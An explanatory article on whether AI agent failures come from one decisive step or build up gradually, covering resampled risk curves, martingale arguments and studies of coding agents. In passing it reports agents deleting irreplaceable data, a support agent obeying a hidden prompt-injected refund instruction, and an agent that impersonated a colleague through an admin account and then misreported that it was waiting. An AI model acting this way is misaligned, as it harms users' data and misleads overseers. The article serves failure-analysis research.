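# Gradual accumulation of risk versus a single decisive step in AI agent failures

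## What does it mean for a bad outcome to be decided at one step or built up over many?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing a command, reading the result, and choosing the next command, often for dozens or hundreds of steps. Some runs end badly because the agent gives a wrong answer or damages something along the way. A single choice may have decided the bad outcome, or many steps may each have made it a little more likely. Researchers can now study which happened by returning the agent to successive points in the run, letting it continue many times from each point, and counting how often it ends badly.

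### Runs, prefixes and risk curves

A language model gives every possible next action a probability, and the software around the model draws one of them. The rule that assigns these probabilities is the agent's *policy*. Because the draw is random, the same agent can attempt the same task twice and get different results. Engineers can reduce the randomness but often cannot remove it. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even at the setting that should make them deterministic, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way providers batch requests.

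A *run*, or trajectory, is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the observations that follow them. It ends in an *outcome*, such as whether the tests pass or whether the database is still intact. A *prefix* is the part of a run up to a given step, together with the state of the world at that step, such as the files on the disk and the messages already sent.

*Resampling* means restarting the same agent many times from one prefix and recording how each continuation ends. Shen, Tang and colleagues did this with coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026). They re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh container (an isolated software environment), checked after every step that the machine's output matched the record, and then gave the agent its own message history with nothing added. They ran at least eight continuations from each regular checkpoint.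 If six of eight end badly, the estimated risk at that prefix is 0.75.

Plotting the risk at every prefix of one run gives its *risk curve*. With h_t for the prefix after t steps and π for the policy,

R_t = Pr(bad outcome | h_t, π).

R_t is the risk of a bad outcome after step t, so R_0 is the risk before the agent has done anything. For a run of T steps that ended badly, R_T is 1. The rise at step t is R_t − R_{t−1}, and the rises add up to 1 − R_0. A curve is a *cliff* if one step accounts for at least half of that total, and *erosion* if the rise is spread over several steps, none of which accounts for half. The threshold of one half is a convention from Shen and colleagues, so two nearly identical curves can fall on opposite sides of it. Among 47 failed coding runs by their main agent, they counted 17 cliffs and 30 erosions.

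A risk curve describes one agent with one step limit. A more careful model continuing from the same prefix would have a different chance of a bad outcome.

### An example: the deleted database

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, describe a real run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still passed its outcome check. They judged every step reasonable on its own terms, but they did not resample the run, so how the risk changed from step to step is unknown.

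In a similar invented case, a company tells an agent to free disk space on a server, and eight steps later the agent has deleted a live customer database. The table lists the steps and two possible risk curves for the run.

| Step | What the agent does | Risk afterwards, curve A | Risk afterwards, curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing yet) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | lists the disks | 0.10 | 0.20 |
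| 2 | reads a folder listing | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 3 | reads a configuration file | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 4 | concludes that the folder is a stale copy | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 5 | writes a deletion script | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 6 | skips the backup check | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 7 | does a dry run | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 8 | deletes the folder | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On curve A, the first three steps barely change the risk. Step 3 lowers it slightly, as it might if the configuration file contained a hint that the folder was in use. At step 4 the agent concludes that the folder is a stale copy, and the risk jumps by 0.70. This jump is a cliff, accounting for 78 percent of the total rise of 0.90. Nine in ten continuations from just before step 4 leave the database intact, although the agent has read the same listing and the same file in all of them.

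No step in curve B adds more than 0.12, or 13 percent of the total, so the curve is an erosion. The risk is already 0.44 by the time the agent draws its false conclusion, because earlier steps led the agent towards this folder and away from others it could have cleared.

The transcript shows the same eight steps in either case. The curves differ in what the agent would have done in other runs, which the transcript doesn't record.

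### What people mean by "the step"

Ask five engineers which step destroyed the database and they may give different answers without disagreeing about any fact.

Step 8 executes the harm on both curves. The step that executes the harm is the easiest to find and often the least informative. Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to refund the money, calls the refund tool and then sends the customer a polite reply. Shah calls blaming the tool call a category error, because the call only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

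The *first error* is the earliest step that a person or model reading the transcript judges to be a mistake. In the database run, that could be step 4 if the configuration file showed that the folder was in use. If the file was ambiguous, a reader might instead mark step 6, because skipping a backup check is a recognisable lapse. Rahman and colleagues told annotators to judge each step on what the agent knew at the time, and to count it as an error only if it led the task away from a solution. This rule is better suited to identifying errors in failed tasks than to identifying harmful actions. In a separate audit, the same team flagged 65 unsafe actions, and 54 percent of them were in steps labelled correct.

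The *decisive step* is the step with the largest single rise in risk. On curve A, it is step 4. On curve B, steps 2 to 6 tie for the largest rise, at 0.12 each, so an engineer would learn very little from calling any one of them decisive.

The *commitment point* is the last step at which redrawing the agent's choice still measurably lowers the risk. The idea comes from Shah, who redraws a step from the unchanged policy and lets the agent continue. Redrawing step 8 on curve A means restarting from the prefix after step 7, where one continuation in twenty still leaves the database intact. Detecting this effect depends on the number of restarts. A researcher who runs ten will see the database lost in all of them about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power) and will then place the commitment point earlier.

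The *point of no return* is the first step from which the risk stays above a high level fixed in advance. With the level at 0.8, it is step 5 on curve A and step 7 on curve B. The name is too strong, because after step 5 the database is still intact and a person could still stop the agent. But the agent is now unlikely to stop on its own.

Annotations of real runs show similar gaps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace failed runs back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. For 88 runs, they could compare this origin with the step that a human had labelled as the one whose correction would have saved the run. The two were the same in 40 runs. The origin came earlier in 37, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step only acted on it, and later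 in the remaining 11. The visible symptom appeared a median of two thirds of the run after the origin. All of these runs failed, and the comparison is between a model's judgement and a human's, neither of which measures risk.

### Why the shape matters

Under curve A, an engineer can target the one choice that mattered. A supervisor can return the risk to 0.10 by sending the agent back to the prefix after step 3. The engineer can also require the agent to check for recent writes before it calls a folder stale, or train it further on that choice.

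Under curve B, the same repair helps little. Undoing step 4 lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.44, and only restarting the run brings it back to 0.10. The remedy has to address the whole run, for instance by making every step slightly safer or by restarting once the risk gets too high.

Blocking the deletion itself would protect the database on either curve. But the block must distinguish it from the many routine deletions made by an agent whose job is to free disk space. Simple filters do badly at this. In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, a scan for suspicious text patterns missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions.

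### Two opposed expectations

Most research on *failure attribution*, the task of identifying the step responsible for a failed run, assumes a single decisive error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) established this approach in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures of systems in which several agents cooperate. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and making the later actions correct as well, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several such errors, they choose the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also aims to identify the earliest decisive error, which it distinguishes from the step where the failure becomes visible. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) state the assumption directly in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal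 Where Agents Go Wrong?*, writing that a run may have hundreds of steps, "while only one early decision introduces the error".

Each step builds on the results of earlier ones, so one mistake can lead to many more. In a web-browsing run that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reproduce, a wrong click at step 12 took the agent to an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover over the following steps also went astray. A count of visible errors would make that failure look gradual, although it had one source.

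By definition, a decisive error exists in any failed run that some correction would have saved, whatever the shape of the risk curve. Finding one is therefore weak evidence that a single step decided the outcome. On curve B, where risk builds up gradually, correct choices from step 4 onward would have saved the database, and so would correct choices from step 6 onward. Rahman and colleagues also treat the first mistake as the event that decides a run, yet they report no such turning point in about 43 percent of failed runs and describe those failures as building up gradually. They base that description on the absence of a labelled mistake and did not measure risk curves.

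The *compounding-error argument* leads to the opposite expectation. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who applied it to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model produces in sequence. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and errors are independent, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. PPC Land reports that LeCun presented this formula in a seminar at New York University and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to the steps of a long task. If every step has the same 99 percent chance of being correct, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time and a task of 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time, though no single step is especially likely to fail.

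Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no error repair. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, therefore treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law.

The assumption about repair also matters for a single run. If no error is ever repaired, a run is sound until its first error and lost from then on. Its risk of failure therefore jumps to certainty in one step, even though the success rate over many runs falls smoothly with length. Erosion, the real alternative to one decisive error, requires missteps that each make failure more likely but not certain, like the early steps of curve B.

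Some runs fit either description. Wang and colleagues describe one in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. "No single step is a familiar model error", they write, and they attribute the damage to how the steps connect. But in their record of the run, they identify the choice to rename the account as the origin of the failure. Restarting the agent from just before and just after that choice would show how much of the risk came from it.

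Most of the evidence on either side concerns failed tasks, not harm. Shen and colleagues' curves come from coding problems that the agent did not solve. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or outside system. The 65 unsafe actions are cases of real harm, three quarters of them irreversible, but there are no risk curves for them, and Shah's demonstrations use mock tools. The difference between failure and harm matters because an agent can fail a task by running out of steps, but it can delete a database only by taking an action. In Shen and colleagues' main experiment, 31 percent of the continuations failed because they ran out of steps. Part of the rise in a failure curve can therefore come from the agent having fewer steps left, which by itself would not make a harmful deletion more likely.

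## How can risk build up if the average step leaves it unchanged?

All eight steps on curve B in the database example raise the risk of losing the database, but no policy can raise the risk on average. Across all the ways a run might continue from a given prefix, the change in risk at the next step averages exactly zero. The average risk climbs steadily only among the runs that ended badly.

### The average step

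Suppose an agent has reached prefix h_t, where the risk is R_t. The next step can turn out in several ways, depending on which action the software draws and what the environment returns. Each result leads to a new prefix with its own risk. Every continuation passes through exactly one of these new prefixes, so the share that ends badly is the average of the new risks, weighted by how likely each one is:

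R_t = E[R_{t+1} | h_t].

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*: its expected next value always equals its present value.

On curve A, step 4 raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.80. If the agent draws its false conclusion one time in ten, the risk must fall to about 0.02 on average in the other nine cases, because 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.022 ≈ 0.10. In those nine cases, which are not shown on curve A, the agent works out that the folder is in use.

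The average step leaves risk unchanged even for agents that get worse as their transcripts grow longer. R_0 is the share of whole runs that end badly, so it already includes the effect of any late deterioration.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will lose an election after a single gaffe and is equally likely to make one on any day. The politician's chance of winning rises slightly with each safe day and drops to zero at the gaffe. The compounding-error argument implies the same pattern when no error can be repaired. With a 1 percent chance of error at each of 100 steps, an agent's risk starts at 0.634, and a safe first step lowers it to 0.630 because there is one fewer chance to err. The agent's risk falls with every safe step, but its *hazard*, the chance of failing at the next step if it has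 not failed yet, stays at 1 percent.

### Looking back from a bad ending

Suppose a prefix has a risk of 0.10, and the next step moves the risk to either 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability. Of 1,000 runs through this prefix, 500 move to 0.05, and 25 of those end badly. The other 500 move to 0.15, and 75 of those end badly. The average risk after the step is still 0.10 across all 1,000 runs, but it is 0.125 among the 100 bad runs, because the risk rose in 75 of them and fell in only 25. Among the 900 good runs, it is about 0.097.

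Bayes' rule gives the general result. A run whose next risk is r ends badly with probability r, compared with R_t for all runs from the prefix. That branch is therefore r/R_t times as common among bad runs as among all runs. Averaging r with these new weights gives

E[R_{t+1} | h_t, bad outcome] = E[R_{t+1}² | h_t] / R_t = R_t + Var(R_{t+1} | h_t) / R_t.

The variance measures how widely the possible next risks spread around R_t. In the example it is 0.0025, and dividing by 0.10 gives the extra 0.025. The variance is positive whenever a step can change the risk, so the risk in bad runs rises on average at every such step. For a given spread, the rise is larger when the current risk is lower. The same spread of 0.05 either way would add only 0.005 at a risk of 0.50.

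Hart and Rinott (2020) proved this reweighting for a person who updates a belief in *Posterior Probabilities*, although its consequence for averages had already appeared in the literature. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) describe a similar effect in *Suspense and Surprise*. If a sports channel showed only games with comeback victories, the comebacks would never surprise its viewers.

The same algebra applies to harm and to failed tasks. The failed coding runs that Shen and colleagues measured came from tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. The estimated starting risk was therefore between 0.25 and 0.75, and every curve had to end at 1 because the runs failed. The average of such curves would slope upward for any policy, so the slope is not evidence that the agent gets worse as it works. The size and position of the individual rises are informative, because selecting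 failed runs fixes the total rise but not how it is divided among the steps.

The guaranteed rise also depends on selecting runs by the same outcome that the curve measures. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely states, two of which count as good. The probability of a good state starts at 0.667. If one particular good state is the true one, the expected probability of a good state after the next signal can be lower, at 0.657. Similarly, if a curve measures the risk of any failure but a researcher keeps only the runs that ran out of steps, the average risk among those runs can fall at some steps.

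### How much the risk moves in total

The martingale property also fixes how much movement a policy's risk curves contain on average. Let p be the starting risk, R_0. From a given prefix, the expected squared change at the next step is E[R_{t+1}²] − R_t², because the average of R_{t+1} is R_t. When these terms are added up over a whole run and averaged over all runs, everything cancels except E[R_T²] − p². The final risk R_T is either 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its average over all runs is p. Therefore

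E[Σ (R_{t+1} − R_t)²] = p − p² = p(1 − p).

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The probability of two heads starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a squared change of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then moves to 0 or 1, and the squared changes add up to 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4.

Ely and colleagues call this fixed total a "budget of variance". For a starting risk of 0.10 it is 0.09, and very different policies can produce it:

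| | One decisive step | Many small moves |
|---|---|---|
| How the risk moves | from 0.10 straight to 0 or 1 | up or down by 0.01 at a time |
| Average number of moves | 1 | 900 |
| Average sum of squared changes | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average total distance moved | 0.18 | 9 |

The last row has no fixed value because small moves go back and forth, so they add up to a much larger total before the outcome is settled. The table also shows that gradual change takes many steps. If an agent starts at a risk of 0.10 and has 100 steps, the typical change per step (the root mean square) is at least 0.03. With eight steps, it is at least 0.11.

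Ely and colleagues studied how a storyteller should distribute a fixed total of expected squared movement in the reader's belief. They define suspense by the variance of the reader's next belief, and surprise by how far the belief has just moved. When there are two possible endings, most chapters of the most suspenseful story slightly strengthen the reader's belief about the ending. Rare plot twists reverse it, and these become larger and less likely as the story goes on. The most surprising long story shifts the belief a little in every chapter. Both stories have the same total expected squared movement, so we can't infer from the identity whether risk will change gradually or suddenly.

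The identity is about the average over good and bad runs, so a single risk curve cannot violate it. The squared changes add up to about 0.50 on curve A and 0.10 on curve B, and both totals are possible with a starting risk of 0.10.

Over many sequences, the identity can be used to test whether forecasts are rational. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20 percent more movement than the identity allows. After they removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise, prices on the sports betting market Betfair came close to satisfying it. Anyone applying the test to agents would also have to remove noise. At a true risk of 0.50, two estimates based on eight continuations each have an expected squared difference of 0.0625 by chance alone. Four such comparisons would add up to 0.25, the total expected movement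 the identity allows from a starting risk of 0.50.

### Near misses

A low starting risk p also limits how many runs can ever become dangerous. Suppose a researcher pauses each run when its risk first reaches L. If the paused runs were resumed, at least a share L of them would end badly. Since only a share p of all runs end badly, the share that ever reaches L is at most p/L.

If risk starts at 0.10, at most 12.5 percent of runs ever reach 0.80. These include all the bad runs, which are 10 percent of the total, so at most 2.5 percent of runs reach 0.80 and still end well. The limit is looser at lower levels. Up to 20 percent of runs can reach 0.50, and up to 10 percent can reach it and still end well, which is one in nine of all good runs.

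Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) show in *The Blown Lead Paradox* that the limit is exact when the probability moves smoothly through L, and that jumps over L make the true share smaller. Near misses among successful runs are therefore evidence about whether risk changes gradually or jumps. If an agent's risk rises and falls gradually, about one successful run in nine should have peaked at 0.50 or higher. If its risk jumps straight from 0.10 to 0 or 1, none will have. Checking this requires risk curves for successful runs as well as failed ones.

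Pipping-Gamón and Wyner developed these results for the win probabilities that broadcasters publish during games. If neither team starts above 90 percent, the eventual loser should reach 90 percent at some point in up to one game in nine, so losing from that position is less remarkable than it sounds. They tested the probabilities that ESPN published from 2018 to 2024 and found no overall departure from the benchmark in 1,848 American football games, but too many extreme collapses in 8,276 basketball games. Basketball teams that crossed 95 percent lost 6.5 percent of the time, while the published figures implied 4.2 percent. Forecasts may lack the martingale property that true probabilities always have, and researchers could check a monitor's running estimates of an agent's risk in the same way.

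### Falls in risk

Because the average change is zero, rises and falls balance across all runs. Falls are also common in runs that end badly. *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (Aldous and Shkolnikov, 2012) uses a standard formula for a probability that moves continuously. Starting at x, the probability reaches a higher level b before a lower level a with probability (x − a)/(b − a). A risk that starts at 0.50 therefore reaches 1 before 0.25 in a third of runs and falls to 0.25 in the rest. A quarter of the runs in which risk halves this way still end badly, and they make up a third of all bad runs.

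Shen and colleagues found clear recoveries on only two curves, which is probably an undercount. Many checkpoints had only eight continuations, so a fall from four failures to two could easily be chance. They also classified cliffs and erosion from a smoothed version of each curve in which the risk cannot fall. Such falls may or may not come from agents repairing their own errors.

A failed run can thus contain actions that made failure less likely. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that drops a hammer, tries to pick it up again and runs out of time. A common training method penalises every action in the failed run equally, including the attempts to recover. The researchers kept the penalty up to the last visible error from which the robot did not recover, and removed it for later actions. Average success across seven simulated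 tasks was higher than with the full penalty. Anyone who assigns blame to steps by how much each raised the risk also has to decide how to treat steps that lowered it.

### When these results hold

Measured risk follows these rules only if the restarted agent faces the same situation as the original and uses the same policy, including sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the agent's choices are. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for single tokens. A token's *advantage* is how much choosing it raises the expected score above the average at that point. The mean advantage is zero when the policy that generated the run also chooses the token. When a different policy chooses, the mean can differ from zero by an amount that depends on how far the two policies' probabilities diverge.

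Each continuation must also have the same remaining budget as the original run, so Shen and colleagues gave it only the steps that run had left. If the continuation from every prefix got a full budget, an agent near the end of its run would appear to have more time than it really had, and the average step could seem to lower the risk.

Finally, the restored environment must match the original, since a missing file could change what the agent does next. Shen and colleagues therefore discarded any run that failed their replay check. They also restarted five runs from the beginning and compared the success rates with those of the agent's original attempts at the same tasks. They found no detectable difference for any of the five, though a test this small would reveal only a large one.

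## What shapes do the risk curves of failed agent runs take?

Shen and colleagues made the most direct measurement so far by restarting two coding agents from many points in 107 failed runs. The risk curves were cliffs in about a third of the runs and erosions in the rest. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether a reader of the transcript can tell where a run went wrong, and whether restarting the agent there helps. The curves measure failure at coding tasks, not harm.

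### From failed run to curve

Shen and colleagues used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software projects. An agent succeeds at a task if its code changes pass the project's tests. Their main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, and had at most 100 steps per run.

The agent attempted every task eight times and succeeded in 68 percent of the 1,200 runs. The researchers then took at most three failed runs from each task with two to six successes. About a quarter of the runs they tried to replay failed the replay check, usually because a command printed a random value that changed the second time. This left 47 failed runs from 18 tasks.

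Restarting the agent many times from every step would have cost too much, so they concentrated the continuations where the risk seemed to move:

1. They ran eight continuations from the start of the run, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from just before the final step.
2. Where two neighbouring estimates differed by at least 0.25, they measured the midpoint and kept halving the interval, following the larger change each time, until they reached a single step or could no longer tell neighbouring changes apart.
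3. They increased the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest change they had found.
4. They searched for the point of no return, which they defined as the earliest step from which they could be 95 percent confident that the risk stayed above 0.85. This took 24 continuations without a success.

Each curve used 331 continuations on average, spread over about 24 points, including some extra continuations at steps that language models had labelled as mistakes. The median run had 75 steps, so most steps have no estimate of their own.

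### A number for the shape

Shen and colleagues summarise each curve with a concentration measure, C, which is the largest single rise in risk divided by the sum of all rises:

C = max(rise) / Σ(rises).

Falls in risk count as zero. The researchers plot the probability of success, so they define C by drops in that probability. Risk is one minus the probability of success, so each drop is an equal rise in risk and C is the same either way.

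On curve A in the database example, the largest rise is 0.70 and all the rises add up to 0.92, so C is 0.70/0.92, or about 0.76. The sum exceeds the net rise of 0.90 because the risk fell by 0.02 at step 3. On curve B, C is 0.12/0.90, or about 0.13. If the whole rise happened in one step, C would be 1.

Noise can make a cliff look like an erosion. Estimates from eight continuations fluctuate, and every upward fluctuation adds to the sum in C's denominator. The researchers therefore computed C from the smoothed (fitted) curves, on which the rises add up to the total rise and C is the largest step's share of it.

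One of the two clear recoveries came in a run on the web framework Django. Six of eight continuations from step 60 failed, but all eight from step 70 succeeded, so the agent had apparently got back on track before it eventually failed. The fitted curve does not show this drop in risk.

### Cliffs and erosions

Across the main agent's 17 cliffs and 30 erosions, the median C is 0.39. If the runs were independent, the true share of cliffs could plausibly be between 24 and 50 percent. Several runs share a task, so the uncertainty is larger than that range suggests.

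The labels "cliff" and "erosion" divide a continuum. Values of C run from 0.20 to 0.71 with no clear gap, and only three curves lie above that, at 0.95 or more. Four cliffs have a C of 0.50, and one erosion has a C of 0.49. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would leave 11 cliffs, and lowering it to 0.4 would produce 23.

No curve rose as evenly as curve B. This may partly reflect the coarse measurements, since an estimate from eight continuations can only change in steps of 0.125. On a curve that starts at a risk of 0.50, one step is a quarter of the total rise.

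The shape seems to depend more on the run than on the task. Of the 17 tasks with at least two curves, 12 produced both a cliff and an erosion. The same agent working on the same bug could lose most of its chance of success at one step in one attempt and gradually over many steps in another.

C measures how concentrated the rise was, but not how large. Multiplying C by the total rise gives the size of the largest jump, as in these five runs from the study:

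| Software project | Risk at the start | Largest rise | C | Step of largest rise | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 19 of 47 | cliff |
| SymPy | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 15 of 57 | erosion |
| Sphinx | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 51 of 100 | erosion |
| Matplotlib | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 6 of 57 | cliff |
| Django | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 2 of 90 | cliff |

These are fitted values, and the starting risks are rough estimates. The agent had failed the scikit-learn task in two of its eight initial attempts, so its true starting risk was above zero.

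The SymPy run counts as an erosion and the Django run as a cliff, even though the SymPy run's largest jump was seven times the size of the Django run's. Among the 17 cliffs, the median jump was about 0.27, compared with 0.16 among the erosions, and only the scikit-learn run had a jump above 0.40. Five of the cliffs began at a risk of 0.82 or higher, and four of those were rises of 0.06 or less. This agent rarely produced a curve like A, where a run that is going well collapses at one step.

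### When the largest rise comes

The decisive step came early, at a median of 28 percent of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first code edit, so the largest loss usually happened while the agent was still investigating.

At that step, the agent was reading something, such as a file or a search result, in 81 percent of runs and editing in only 6 percent. Reads made up 75 percent of all steps, so a step picked at random would be a read almost as often.

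In a Matplotlib run, a harmless action coincided with a large rise in risk. The agent was investigating a bug in the spacing of subfigures. After it read the relevant class at step 5, 23 of 32 continuations failed, a risk of 0.72. At step 6 it searched for a different class, having concluded that the spacing must be handled there, and all 32 continuations from that point failed. (The fitted rise in the table is smaller because the fit averages the risk estimate at step 5 with higher ones from earlier in the run.) The search changed nothing, and Shen and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent's commitment to a wrong explanation of the bug, 17 steps before it edited any code.

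A wrong idea can also take longer to settle the outcome. In a run on the algebra library SymPy, the agent wrongly decided at step 7 that a particular function was introducing invalid values, but 20 of 32 continuations from that point still succeeded. The risk then climbed over about twenty steps as the agent pursued the idea. The curve is an erosion with a C of only 0.20, because the agent could still have dropped the idea long after step 7, though a person reading the transcript might reasonably trace the whole failure to that step.

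Other studies of coding agents also suggest that many failures come from misunderstanding the bug. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents and found that even their failed runs identified the right files in 72 to 81 percent of cases. On one Django bug, two of the agents reproduced the faulty behaviour but misjudged its source and built increasingly complicated fixes in the wrong place. The study did not measure risk, so it can't show when those runs became unlikely to succeed.

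In 14 of the 30 erosions, the risk stayed roughly level until its largest rise and then built up further in smaller steps. The risk also started level in 12 of the 17 cliffs. The two shapes differed mainly in how much risk was still to be added after the largest rise. The point of no return came a median of 2 steps after the decisive step on cliffs and 13 steps after it on erosions, or 6 over all runs.

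Human annotators often place the critical error later than the measured risk curves suggest. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the earliest mistake responsible for failure in 486 runs, most of them customer-service tasks and the rest coding. These mistakes often fell in the middle or later part of the run, which the researchers attribute to the time agents spend gathering information before deciding. The difference from the measured curves could come from the tasks or from the method. Annotators need a visible mistake to mark, but risk can rise before the agent does anything visibly wrong.

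### A weaker agent fails differently

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved the task in only 34 percent of its runs. Of its 60 curves, 20 were cliffs and 40 were erosions, and the decisive step came at a median of 27 percent of the way through the run. The split and the median are both close to those of the main agent.

The similarity is partly misleading. Nine of the smaller agent's 20 cliffs fell at the last step, where the main agent had none. In all nine runs, that step was the agent submitting its work, and it raised the risk by between 0.41 and 0.91. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the risk was still about 0.15 after 39 steps, and then the agent submitted a patch that failed the tests. Most continuations from just before the submission succeeded, presumably because the agent kept working on the patch instead of submitting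 it.

Two agents can have nearly the same proportion of cliffs for different reasons. The main agent's largest losses tended to come from a wrong diagnosis, while some of the smaller agent's came from stopping at the wrong moment. An engineer could address the badly timed stops with a check before submission, but that check would come too late for most of the wrong diagnoses.

The smaller agent's other curves are harder to interpret. It ran out of steps in 58 percent of its continuations, and when the researchers re-measured ten runs with a full step budget, the largest rise came later in all ten.

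### Doomed tasks

Many failed runs have no decisive step because the agent had almost no chance from the beginning. Shen and colleagues call a task *doomed* if the agent succeeds in at most one of eight attempts, which puts the estimated starting risk at 0.875 or higher. The risk can then rise by at most 0.125 in total.

The main agent had 36 doomed tasks out of 150, and the smaller agent had 78. Because nearly every attempt at a doomed task fails, these tasks account for 280 of the main agent's 380 failed runs, or 74 percent, and 77 percent of the smaller agent's. Tasks of medium difficulty, from which all the curves come, account for only 22 and 21 percent, respectively. The typical failed run in this experiment is therefore best attributed to an agent that was not capable enough for the task or had too few steps to complete it, rather than to any one step it took.

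A run on a task the agent is very likely to fail could still contain a cliff if the agent happened to find the right approach and then abandoned it. But this must be rare. If the starting risk is 0.95, the same limit that applies to near misses means at most 10 percent of runs can reach an even chance of success. That 10 percent includes the 5 percent that succeed, so at most 5 percent of runs reach an even chance and then fail.

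Eight attempts are too few to sort tasks reliably. A task with a true success rate of 30 percent would appear doomed about a quarter of the time. Conversely, some nearly doomed tasks seem to have passed as solvable and been included among the curves. The agent solved one Django task in two of its first eight attempts but failed all 24 fresh attempts the researchers ran later. The task's three curves start at risks of 0.93 to 0.95, and two of them count as cliffs. In one of those two, and in one Matplotlib run, the researchers placed the point of no return at step 0, before the agent had done anything.

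The study also left out failures on tasks that the agent nearly always solves. The main agent had only 16 such failures. Shen and colleagues expect the risk in these runs to stay near zero until late in the run, but they did not measure it.

### Beyond failed coding tasks

That omission matters for harm. If an agent rarely deletes databases, a run that ends in a deletion starts at low risk, like a failure on an easy task, and nearly all of the risk must arise during the run. The measured curves start at a median risk of 0.50, so they are weak evidence of whether such a large rise would come at one step or over many.

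A curve that tracks the risk of task failure can also miss harm entirely. In one run from Rahman and colleagues, the agent destroyed the only copy of an experiment and still passed the outcome check, so the run's risk of task failure would end at zero. To measure when the harm became likely, researchers would need to generate new continuations of the run and score them for the harmful action.

The evidence is also narrow because both agents use models from the same family and the same surrounding software, and they worked on the same benchmark. Risk curves may have different shapes when agents browse the web or negotiate with customers, especially where the environment is less predictable than a fixed set of files.

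No other study from 2026 appears to have plotted comparable resampled curves for whole agent runs, but several measure something close. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) uses 64 continuations at each measured position in written solutions to mathematics problems. It defines a "cliff" as a drop in the chance of success that exceeds an adaptive threshold, which may be less than half of the total loss. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) studies agents and measures the effect of an intervention at every step of every run. This shows where help is useful, which can differ from where an unaided agent's chance of success falls. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a model to predict the outcome from an unfinished run. When runs were stopped at a confidence threshold of 0.8, the predictions were right about three quarters of the time. Such predictions require much less computation than resampling, but they estimate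 risk from patterns in other runs.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for gradual failure. Lee analysed 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks involving applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Each model had three attempts at each task. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference.

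For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. Each run's score was the number of tools it shared with this list, divided by the number of tools that appeared in either the run or the list, so a perfect match scored 1. Successful and failed runs had nearly the same scores at first. Halfway through, the difference was 0.012, which is within the range of chance. It grew to 0.015 at three quarters and 0.039 at the end. Lee concludes that failure is "a gradual compound process, not a single pivotal mistake".

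The data don't support such a strong conclusion. If every failed run went wrong suddenly, but at a different moment, the average difference would still grow smoothly. A list of tool names also can't show that a diagnosis was wrong. The agent in the Matplotlib run lost its remaining chance of success at a step where it searched for a file, which agents often do in successful runs too. Some of the late difference may also result from failure, because a run that has already gone wrong may never reach the tools needed to finish the task.

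Lee's results count against the explanation that agents in failed runs usually pick an obviously wrong tool near the beginning. They are compatible with the early rises that Shen and colleagues measured, because an agent can choose the usual tools and misunderstand what it finds. Lee proposes an experiment that would come closer to settling the matter. Researchers would copy a run at the three-quarter mark, let one copy continue, return the other to the usual sequence of tools, and compare how often each succeeds.

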